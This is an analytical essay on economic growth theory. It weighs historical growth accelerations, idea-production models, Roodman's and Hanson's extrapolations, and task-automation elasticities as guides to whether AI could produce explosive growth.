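The argument about the economist of 1600 relies on a claim that Clancy tested and found to be false, that 3% growth was as far outside the economist's experience as 30% growth is outside ours.

British output per person grew 0.07% a year on average from 1252 to 1652. Ten times that is only 0.7%, and single years with growth that fast were fairly common, because harvests and epidemics moved output up and down by much more. Today, single years at ten times the average are much rarer. To see how large the contrast can be, suppose that growth follows a bell curve, with the swings of 4 and 3 points used earlier. Growth would then have beaten 0.7% in about 44% of medieval years. From an average of 2%, a year of 20% growth would come less than once in a hundred million years. (Real economies have more extreme years than a bell curve allows, as the American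 recovery from the Great Depression showed.)

Someone in 1700 would therefore have already seen 1% growth in many good years. Growth later settled at that rate because bad years stopped cancelling out the good ones, which fits Broadberry's view of the Industrial Revolution. People in frontier economies today have no comparable experience of 20% growth.

Clancy then measured the whole acceleration, which was about 15-fold, in standard deviations of yearly growth. A jump of the same number of standard deviations today would take growth in frontier economies to around 2.8% a year. Adding his 0.95 percentage points to 2% gives a similar figure, 3%, while multiplying 2% by the ratio gives 29%, about ten times as much.

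His first finding seriously weakens the claim that people in 1600 or 1700 had as much reason for disbelief as people now. It is less clear that 2.8% is a good forecast. Medieval output swung widely because most people farmed and a wet summer could ruin the crop, but a good harvest doesn't show that an economy can grow for decades. As farming shrank, so did yearly variation. That alone means that a jump of the same size under Clancy's measure now amounts to fewer percentage points of growth, even though a steadier economy isn't obviously harder to speed up. Errors in the reconstructed early figures can also look like yearly swings, which would make the Industrial Revolution look smaller than it was. The measure seems better suited to judging how surprising a growth rate would be than to predicting one.

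### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

All these comparisons take for granted that an economy left to itself keeps growing at a steady percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it doesn't. He finds that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so it follows a straight line instead of a curve that gets steeper:

TFP next year = TFP this year + b

The growth rate is then b divided by the current level of TFP, so it falls as TFP rises. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 1 a year, it grows 1% in the first year and 0.5% a year once it reaches 200.

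The yearly gain itself occasionally increases. Philippon (2023) dates these increases to around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and links them to general-purpose technologies, the last to the spread of electricity. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes his data as covering Britain from 1600 to 1914 and the United States from 1890 onwards. The additive model outperforms the exponential one in every country that has TFP figures.

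If this is right, it affects the argument from precedent in several ways.

The measured ratio of new to old growth rates depends on the period over which growth is measured. Suppose TFP starts at 100 and gains 1 a year for fifty years, then 3 a year for the next fifty. At the break the growth rate triples, from 0.67% to 2%. But average growth is 0.8% in the first half-century and 1.4% in the second, so half-century averages like Christiano's give a ratio of only 1.7. In this example, they understate the jump, which works against his argument.

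After each jump, the growth rate starts to fall again, and in the long run it approaches zero. People still get richer by a larger amount each year, because better technology makes it worthwhile to build more machines. If capital's weight is one third, output per worker rises with TFP to the power of 1.5, so as TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3, output per worker goes from 1 to 2.8 to 5.2.

Breaks are also rare. Three in about 370 years implies roughly an 8% chance per decade, though the small sample makes this estimate uncertain. If there is no break, a forecaster should start from a falling growth rate instead of a constant 2%.

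The additive model accounts for the American slowdown fairly well. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, TFP rose from 100 in 1948 to about 158 in 1973. Extending that rise in a straight line would have given a forecast of 263 for 2018, and extending the growth rate would have given 362. The actual figure was about 215. The straight line was much closer but still far too high, because the average yearly gain fell from 2.3 points to 1.3. This fall fits poorly with a single straight line since 1930, although Philippon, using different data covering a longer period, found no slowdown in American TFP.

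*Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) also argues that post-war growth in rich countries looks linear, and cites an earlier study that found linear growth in 15 of 20 countries and exponential growth in the other five. The newest version of the research, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), finds that professional forecasts fit the additive model too. Its claim is a little narrower than before, since it now describes American TFP growth as "conditionally additive". The abstract applies the claim to the United States and to international TFP series.

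The case for the additive model is less clear over the long run. Yearly gains got larger at each of Philippon's breaks, and a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can follow an exponential curve fairly closely. The additive model explains growth between breaks well, but a forecast of AI's effect is a forecast about the next break, and the model doesn't predict that break's size or date.

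### Forecasts scaled from industrial revolutions

Ye and colleagues project growth of 4.1% in 2100 if AI turns out like an industrial revolution, but this figure is an assumption of their model rather than a finding. They had little direct evidence on so large an effect, so they calculated the ratio of the new growth rate to the old one in each of three past revolutions, and used these ratios to set their model so that growth rises about 2.3 times by 2100.

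The next table shows what their three episodes give when one multiplies or adds, starting from their baseline of 1.8%.

| Episode | What they measure | Before and after (% a year) | Multiple | By ratio (% a year) | By difference (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, about 1760–1840 | English productivity | 0.2 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Second, about 1870–1914 | World output per person | 0.54 and 1.20 | 2.24 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
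| Third, after 1970 | World output per person | 1.20 and 2.50 | 2.08 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

If the jump is instead measured in percentage points, one as large as the original Industrial Revolution's would raise growth to 2.1%, the same rate Ye and colleagues project if AI is merely like earlier information technology. Their two scenarios, and the large difference in warming between them, therefore depend heavily on the choice of measure.

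The agreement among the three multiples is also weaker evidence than it appears. The first comes from Bouscasse and his co-authors. Their published ranges allow anything from a slight slowdown to an eightfold rise, and their drafts gave multiples from 1.3 to 4.5. Applying the drafts' multiples to 1.8% growth gives forecasts from 2.4% to 8.1%. The other two multiples are based on world averages, which include catch-up growth in countries such as China. American output per person grew more slowly after 1973 than in the two decades before, so the digital revolution's multiple at the frontier is below one.

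Their cautious scenario is based on published estimates of AI's effect on productivity rather than on a historical multiple. They chose an estimate near the bottom of the range, a rise in TFP of 0.265% over ten years, which is half the economist Daron Acemoglu's central estimate. In this scenario, output per person is about 4% higher by the middle of the century and 14% higher by its end than it would otherwise be.

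### Forecasts scaled from electricity and computing

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used smaller precedents, the spread of electricity in the 1920s and of computing around 2000, to estimate how much a similar boom from AI would add to productivity growth over a decade. They also made an estimate that uses no precedent, by multiplying four numbers: the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks worth automating, the average cost saving, and labour's share of income. The estimates that Ye and colleagues take from their paper range from 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Added to American TFP growth of 0.4% a year in 2005–2018, that would give growth of 1.1% to 1.7%. The top of that range equals the growth rate during the boom of 1997–2005.

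Aghion and Bunel's lower figure comes from a calculation by tasks. Acemoglu used the same formula and got 0.07 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their assumptions. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI affects 60% of the economy, that half of this is worth automating, and that savings average 40%, while Acemoglu assumes 20%, 23% and 27%. Each of their assumptions is at most three times Acemoglu's, but together they make the result about ten times as large. Forecasts can therefore differ widely even when they don't rely on historical precedents.

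Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, treats the computer boom as the upper limit for AI's effect on productivity growth. American output per hour grew about 3% a year during that boom, and Frey thinks the country would be fortunate if AI matched it. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that adjusts for how hard people and machines are worked grew just 0.2% over the year. These figures are weak evidence about AI's eventual effect, because one year's productivity data are noisy and steam and electricity both took decades to show up in the statistics.

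The AI company Anthropic has published scenarios in which total output grows by 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) compares them with the spread of broadband internet, which added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s and took it to around 5%. For a boom of that size, measuring the jump in percentage points or as a proportion gives similar forecasts. A rise from 4% to 5% is an increase of one percentage point, or one quarter, so from a base of 2% the first measure gives a forecast of 3% and the second 2.5%.

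If growth reached 15.4%, the choice of measure would matter a great deal. Growth would be more than seven times its present rate, which is in line with some of the British ratios, but the rise of 13 percentage points would be larger than any lasting jump at the frontier. The Bennett School of Public Policy likens this extreme scenario to China's growth over the past quarter-century, but that was catch-up growth, and by Christiano's figures Chinese output per person grew at less than half the 15.4% rate.

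Anyone who uses a past boom to forecast AI's effect on growth must also decide how long that effect will last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast inventions like the light bulb, which raise growth only until everyone has one, with two kinds whose effects last longer. Some, like the dynamo, keep improving and prompt further inventions across the economy, and others, like the microscope, make research more productive. During the computer boom of 1997–2005, American output per hour grew 1.6 percentage points a year faster than in the previous period. If AI adds the same amount for eight years and then stops, output per hour will end up about 13% higher than it would have been, and growth will return to its earlier rate. If AI adds that amount for fifty years, output per hour will be more than twice as high as it would have been.

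## What growth theories predict about another jump

A forecaster can learn little from the size of a past growth jump without knowing its cause, and the British figures fit three explanations. If growth rose because Britain ended its dependence on land, which could happen only once, the rise gives no reason to expect another. If growth rose because more people were having ideas, it should rise again whenever the number of minds at work starts to grow faster, and the next rise could be much larger or smaller than the last. If growth rose because countries kept moving workers into research, it should fall once they stop.

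### More people and more ideas

Any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a larger population gains more inventors without having to divide up their inventions. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a theory of long-run growth. He assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are:

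growth rate of technology = g × population

Here g measures how inventive the average person is. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer also assumed that for most of history better technology produced more people instead of richer ones. When farmers learned to grow more food, more of their children survived, until income per person was back where it had started. If land's exponent in the production function is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Population then grows in proportion to technology, which gives:

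growth rate of population = (g ÷ land's exponent) × population

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from a million years BC to 1990, and found growth of about 0.5% a year for every billion people alive. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Starting from the 3 billion people of 1960, the equation gives an infinite population in about 2023. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar equation in 1960 and, presumably as a joke, put the date of infinite population at Friday 13 November 2026.

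In Kremer's data, population growth peaked at about 2.0% a year in the 1960s and fell to 1.8% in the 1980s, when the equation gives 2.3%. He explains this by adding a limit on how fast population can grow. Technology eventually improved faster than families could expand, so incomes began to rise. At low incomes, extra money lets families raise more children, but at high incomes they choose to have fewer, partly because parents' time has become more valuable. Demographers call this fall in births the demographic transition.

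Davidson dates the change to around 1880. Before then, more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who came up with more ideas. Afterwards, more output made people richer but no longer increased the population, so the feedback stopped. In the simplest version of Kremer's theory, technology grows at a constant rate once the population levels off.

Even that is too optimistic, because world population doubled between 1950 and 1990 but the growth rate at the frontier did not double. Kremer therefore also used a more general equation by Charles Jones, in which ideas can become harder to find.

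### Research that gets harder

Jones's equation describes how the stock of ideas, A, grows:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

- dA/dt is the amount added to the stock each year.
- L is research labour, and δ is how productive it is.
- λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output.
- φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have already used up the easy ones.

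Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If research labour grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives:

long-run growth rate of A = λn ÷ (1−φ)

The number of researchers has dropped out, and so has their productivity. Only the growth of research labour affects long-run growth.

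Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts 1−φ at about 3 for the American economy, assuming λ is 1. Long-run growth is then a third of the growth rate of research labour. If the workforce grows 1% a year and the share of workers doing research grows 2%, research labour grows 3% and the stock of ideas grows 1%. Once the research share stops rising, growth in ideas falls towards 0.33%.

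Suppose that ideas are growing at 1% a year and the number of researchers suddenly doubles. Growth jumps to 2%, but new ideas then become harder to find more quickly, and half of the increase in growth is gone after about 14 years. Growth eventually returns to 1%, with the stock of ideas 26% larger than it would have been. These results depend heavily on φ, and the same burst of research could look like a brief boom or a permanent growth jump. For computer chips, Jones puts 1−φ at only about 0.2. At that value, the increase in growth takes some 200 years to fade by half, and the stock of ideas ends up 32 times as large as it would have been.

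Kremer tried to fit both the ancient population record and modern growth, and got a long-run growth rate of 2n, six times Jones's figure. But Kremer assumed that 2% productivity growth could continue indefinitely with a population growing at 1%. Since most of America's post-war growth came from more schooling and a larger research share, both of which must level off, Jones's figure seems the better guide to modern research.

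Technology could speed itself up without more researchers only if φ were above one, and Kremer uses the growth record to rule that out. If φ were above one, the growth rate would rise by more percentage points each century. By his figures, growth per person rose from 0.5% to 2% over the nineteenth century, so it should have passed 3.5% in the twentieth, but it didn't. The later stall in growth does support this conclusion about causes.

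### When machines supply the research labour

When output rises, rich families don't have more children, but firms have more money to buy computers. If computers can do research, L depends on output again.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what this does to Jones's equation. Let A now measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power. AI research labour is then C × A, and substituting it for L gives:

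dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

With a fixed amount of computing power, growth accelerates if λ+φ is greater than one. The sum is −1 with Jones's values for the whole economy, so growth slows, but 1.8 with his value for chips, so growth accelerates. Automating research is therefore not enough by itself to accelerate growth if ideas get harder to find as quickly as they do in the whole economy. In their review of research on full automation, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it alone.

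Spending part of a growing output on more machines adds another source of feedback. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition for the two together to accelerate growth. Let b be the percentage by which output rises when every physical input that can grow with output rises by 1%. In Jones's notation, growth accelerates if:

λ ÷ (1−φ) + b > 1

Suppose output rises 1% and people spend 1% more on both research and physical inputs. The physical inputs raise output by b percent, and the research eventually raises it by λ ÷ (1−φ) percent. If the total is more than 1%, each increase in output leads to a larger percentage increase.

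The table applies this condition to four economies, using Jones's one third for research in all four. The English rows use the exponents that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated. In these rows, labour counts as an input that grows with output, because population still responded to output.

| Economy | Inputs that grow with output | b | Research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England before 1760 | Labour and capital | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
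| England in 1860 | Labour and capital | 0.71 | 0.33 | 1.04 |
| A frontier economy today | Capital | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Machines can do all human work | Capital, including AI workers | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

On these figures, England's feedback was too weak to sustain acceleration until land became less important, and even then it was only just strong enough. The English rows are suggestive at best, because the one-third figure comes from modern American research. The contrast between the last two rows is more robust. It explains why growth at the frontier hasn't accelerated for a century, and why it might accelerate if machines could replace workers, even if ideas kept getting harder to find at the current rate.

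The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such forecasts depend on a "knife edge", since growth eventually slows if capital's exponent, b, is even slightly below one. That is true of a model with capital alone, but Erdil and Besiroglu find that once research is included, b can be as low as 0.68, well below one.

I worry more about λ. Growth models usually assume that it is constant, so each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that this can't hold indefinitely, because a research problem divides into only so many useful tasks that people or machines can do at once. If λ falls towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows, research adds less and less to the sum. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce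 a technological explosion, but thinks this limit weakens the usual empirical case for one.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of feedback in a simple simulation. In it, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere send growth to infinity within six years, though real growth would hit some limit first. Ord also shows that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any particular date. It would reach infinity only if the time each generation of AI needs to produce the next shrank towards zero.

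### Hanson's sequence of eras

The economist Robin Hanson instead looked for regularities in the historical record. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes two million years of world output as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate.

| Era | Began to dominate | Doubling time of world output | Times faster than the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
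| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 |

(For the era before hunting, Hanson uses the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.)

If the next era is faster by a similar factor, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next era will begin in 2067 or 2075. Hanson calls the result fantastic, but argues that similar forecasts would have seemed just as fantastic before earlier transitions.

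Hanson estimated that the world economy was in a slow transition toward doubling every 6.3 years, a pace nobody has observed. When he wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, so growth should have risen since then. But the doubling from 2000 to 2019 took 19 years.

Hanson's forecast also depends on how many jumps he counts, because splitting one large jump into two makes each much smaller. His alternative model divides industrialisation into two steps, with doubling times of 58 years and then 15, and fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. Under this model, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is still very fast but far slower than doubling every fortnight.

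Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century; his preferred model forecast 22-fold growth and the alternative model forecast 35-fold. The alternative model's forecast is impressive, but industrialisation was already well under way in 1900. The test shows that the model could extend a transition in progress, which is easier than predicting when a new one will start.

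### A curve that reaches infinity in 2047

In 2020 the researcher David Roodman described for Open Philanthropy a model that replaces Hanson's eras with a single equation. His data run from 10,000 BC, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each), to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The core of the model is:

growth rate of output = s × output^B

The growth rate is constant if B is zero and rises with the size of the economy if B is positive. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. He added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward into later years. When he simulated 10,000 histories from the same starting point, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

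In the median simulation starting from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never reaches infinity is 1 in 10^69 under the model. Davidson reports that the model's median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043.

The model does much worse on the period since industrialisation. Roodman fitted it to data up to each date in turn and checked its forecast for the next one. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts made with data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data behind those forecasts included the earlier surprises. Since 1990, all the observations have been unusually low relative to the forecasts. Roodman's fitted curve implies growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019, but world output had grown 3.7% a year over the previous nineteen years.

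Davidson attributes the recent shortfall to the demographic transition, since the model in effect assumes that more output still leads to more people. That is a reasonable explanation for why recent growth has been slower than the model predicts, but it can't explain why nineteenth-century growth was faster. Something about industrialisation seems to have changed how the economy grew, in a way that can't be described by one smooth curve.

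Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that will matter later, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could end in either explosion or collapse.

### Was there a long acceleration at all?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2020 that the long record supports theories of steady acceleration much less strongly than these fits suggest. The early data are poor, and a one-time transition fits about as well. In his view, the growth rate may have risen slowly from one level to another between about 1500 and 1900, without accelerating before or after.

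The data are thin. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two long-run estimates of world output that come close to using the best methods. One, by the economist Brad De Long, combines Kremer's population figures with Angus Maddison's income estimates. The other is the Maddison Project's. Maddison's population figures before 1500 rely heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer also used. Much of the evidence therefore comes from McEvedy and Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky" for their early estimates.

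Even at face value, Kremer's figures show little acceleration over most of recorded history. World population grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 500 BC, starting from 50 million people. It grew only 0.04% a year from AD 1 to 1000, and 0.18% a year from 1500 to 1700, starting from 425 million. By Kremer's theory, growth should have risen more than eightfold between the first period and the last. Most of the clear acceleration came before 1000 BC, as farming spread, or after 1700, which fits Garfinkel's view better than Kremer's.

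Kremer points out that random errors in early population estimates hide the pattern he was looking for, faster growth in larger populations. When an estimate is too low, growth afterwards looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Such errors may explain some of the flat stretch, but they are not evidence that growth was accelerating.

His comparison of isolated regions is more persuasive because it doesn't rely on growth rates over time. He compared five regions that had no contact with one another, and their ranking by population in 10,000 BC exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. The chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 120. But Davidson notes that Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, so its large population may not have been the reason it was ahead.

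Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether growth rises in strict proportion to the size of the economy (a B of one), although any B above zero still leads to infinity. He accepted that growth may have risen in separate episodes, but pointed out that Hanson's eras are also separate episodes and lead to an even more extreme forecast. Davidson likewise thinks that anyone who believes in one-time steps must explain why no more will follow. Karnofsky (2021), in *A note on historical economic growth*, concludes that explosive growth from advanced technology remains plausible even if the acceleration story is not entirely accurate.

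These replies show that another jump is possible, but they don't support dates such as 2047, which depend on the smooth curve. If growth rose in steps, a forecaster needs to know what caused each one. Davidson cites a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott in which growth rises once technology is good enough for firms to use less land. The modern equivalent would be technology that lets firms use less human labour.

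### The conditions for explosive growth

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. He thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady economic growth of the past century. If so, economic growth will slow as population growth does, unless AI does the work that extra people used to do. More output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more output.

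Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They describe several routes to it, each with its own conditions:

- **Increasing returns.** AI can replace human labour, and b is above about 0.68.
- **Cheap AI workers.** Even without new ideas, output can grow 30% a year if AI workers are cheap enough to multiply quickly. The most that one can cost is $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people invest. At their 2023 estimate of $15,000 per AI worker, s has to be above 20%, which is quite ordinary. If matching a human brain takes ten times as much computing, people would have to invest everything they produce.
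- **Rapid automation.** If AI took over 90% of tasks, output could rise about 32-fold even if the remaining tasks held production back severely. Spread over ten years, that is 41% a year. With 75% of tasks automated, output rises eightfold, or 23% a year over the same period. These figures assume that machines can do unlimited amounts of the automated work.

The last route would produce an enormous one-off gain in the level of output rather than a lasting jump in growth. The conditions concern what machines can do, what they cost and how quickly ideas get harder to find, not how much growth rose in the Industrial Revolution.

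### Which history to extend

In a survey that Davidson discusses, economists predicted that world output per person would grow by an average of 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all of them thought the average was 90% likely to stay below 5%. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900–2000 but nothing about the longer acceleration, and had not mentioned advanced AI.

Halperin, writing in November 2026, thinks the forecast depends mainly on whether a forecaster starts from 150 years of steady 2% growth or from the much longer record in which the time world output takes to double fell from about 100,000 years to a few decades. The first record measures American output per person, while the second measures total world output.

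Kremer's theory gives a reason to expect the long acceleration to continue only if extra output leads to more inventors, and that stopped happening around 1880. Jones's theory gives no reason to expect either the acceleration or steady growth to continue as long as people do the research, because slower population growth should eventually bring growth below 2%. Garfinkel's one-time transition fits the record of steady growth best, but it doesn't explain why growth settled at 2% or why it should stay there.

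If machines could do nearly all human work, including research, Kremer's condition would hold again and the long record would become more relevant than the recent one. Until then, the recent record is the better guide, and it is also much better measured. Davidson similarly gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future and to the long acceleration for later dates.

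## Whether automating mental work could raise growth again

Christiano defended the idea of another growth jump by analogy. Engines took over physical work from people and animals in the Industrial Revolution, and computers could do the same for mental work. Engineers built looms, cranes and tractors, each for one kind of physical work, rather than a "universal actuator" that could make any movement a person can. Software could likewise take over mental work one job at a time, without artificial general intelligence (AGI).

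Kokotajlo liked the comparison but saw a difference. Having many specialised machines doesn't make a humanoid robot much easier to build, because the hard part is finding the right design. But finding designs is mental work, so software that automates mental work would also help people build AGI. He therefore expected AGI to arrive before narrower software had taken over most jobs.

His main objection was that software had been automating mental work for about seventy years while growth had fallen. New technologies can take time to raise growth, as steam and electricity did. But computers already had a boom, from 1997 to 2005, and it faded. Delay therefore explains the small effect of today's AI, which is only a few years old, better than it explains the small effect of software in general.

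Another reply is that computers have taken over very little mental work so far. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that in mid-2026 AI was already affecting about 14% of American work, and that people used AI for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. This figure leaves out older software and other machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, count every kind of machine and find that by 2023 machines did 81% of the tasks that American businesses need, up from 33% in 1950. So automation in general has increased greatly without raising growth, even if the use of AI has hardly started.

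Charles Jones has a more convincing answer. He compares production to a chain in which computers have greatly strengthened some links and left the others unchanged. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Spending patterns fit this account, in which computing became so cheap that it stopped limiting output. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%.

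If Jones is right, improving existing software will do little for growth. Growth will rise only if computers take on tasks they couldn't do before, and do so faster than machines have in the past.

### How much the remaining tasks hold back output

Economists describe how well one task can make up for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one can't replace another. Suppose half of all spending goes to tasks that AI can do and half to tasks that it can't. Let a and b be how much of each kind gets done. Then:

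output = (½ × a^(−r) + ½ × b^(−r))^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

When a and b are both 1, output is 1. If AI becomes infinitely productive, a goes to infinity and the term containing it falls to zero, which leaves output at (½)^(−1/r), or 2^(1/r).

- If σ is 1/2, r is 1 and output rises to 2^1, or twofold.
- If σ is 2/3, r is 1/2 and output rises to 2^2, or fourfold.

These results are for the case where nobody changes jobs. If the people who did the automated half move to the other half and are equally good at it, b and output both double.

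| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if freed workers do the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 1/2 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2/3 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Some published forecasts depend heavily on the assumption that workers move to new tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's 32-fold gain from automating 90% of tasks matches this calculation when the elasticity is 1/3 and every freed worker is reassigned. Without that reassignment, the gain would be about threefold.

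Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed about how much the tasks that AI can't do would hold back everything else, and the answer is sensitive to the elasticity in the formula. If half the economy became infinitely productive and nobody changed jobs, an output gain of only 50% would imply an elasticity of 0.37, and a fourfold gain would imply 2/3. Both values are below one, so the remaining tasks are essential in either case.

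The evidence doesn't settle which elasticity is right. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, because most studies find that machines and labour substitute poorly for each other, and the figure for individual tasks should be no higher. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that estimates range from below one to above one. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers.

The share of spending matters as well as the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti give the gain from making any set of tasks infinitely productive as:

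output multiple = (1 ÷ (1 − share of spending))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely good software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 1/2. Mental work by people is a third of GDP on the paper's rough figures. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, raise it by half at 1/2, and more than triple it at 3/4.

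These are one-off gains in the level of output. A fourfold gain spread over twenty years would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth during that period and nothing afterward. Growth would stay high only if AI kept taking over more of the remaining tasks.

### What past automation says about future growth

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of American growth has come from machines taking over human tasks. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine is as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while workers hardly improve.

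Jones and Tonetti use official data on private businesses from 1950 to 2023. No official source records which tasks machines do, so they asked a ChatGPT research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. On these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. From this and the official data, they infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

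They then ask what would have happened if machines had never taken over any task they weren't already doing in 1950, but machines and people had still improved at their historical rates. TFP growth, which actually averaged 1.2% a year, would have been at least 87% lower. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did, but the other tasks would have held output back.

The exact figure isn't very reliable. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3. A bigger problem is the use of ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a "heroic measurement". If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the lower bound on how much faster they improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the case for automation as the main source of growth mostly disappears. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have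 improved machines just as quickly if machines had far fewer uses.

If the finding is roughly right, it supports both sides of the 2020 exchange. Christiano's mechanism is real, since automation supplied most of American productivity growth for seventy years. But the growth rate didn't rise, because steady automation produces steady growth. Kokotajlo's question then becomes whether AI will speed up automation.

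As a rough guide, in the model each extra 1% of human tasks that machines take over in a year adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth in output per person, as long as capital's share of income stays steady. If population grows 1% a year, reaching Kokotajlo's 9% growth in total output would require machines to take over nearly 6% of the remaining human tasks every year, more than three times the historical rate. The tasks left for people would then halve every 12 years instead of every 40.

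Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, letting automation produce ideas that lead to more automation. Their March 2026 version has two main cases.

| | Automation continues as before | The whole economy automates like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
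| What happens to income | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In each case they also vary whether machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3%, or approach full automation without reaching it. If automation continues as before, which of these happens makes no visible difference for 75 years.

The slow case offers sceptics only limited support, because growth still eventually approaches 19% a year if the population keeps growing at 1%, though this takes an extremely long time. The 19% figure is very sensitive to how strongly ideas and automation feed back on each other. Jones and Tonetti put the strength of this feedback at 0.95, where 1 would mean explosive growth. At 0.9 the eventual growth rate would be 9%, and at 0.8 it would be 4%. The fast case starts around 2020 with growth about twice the actual American rate,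 which counts against it.

The estimates are still changing. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti found that stopping automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all later TFP growth. They also projected that income would be 19% above trend after forty years. Charles Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show slightly faster growth in the slow case and a peak labeled 13% in the fast case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) places that peak in 2040 and reports that a later version of the Jones and Tonetti paper uses an elasticity of 0.2.

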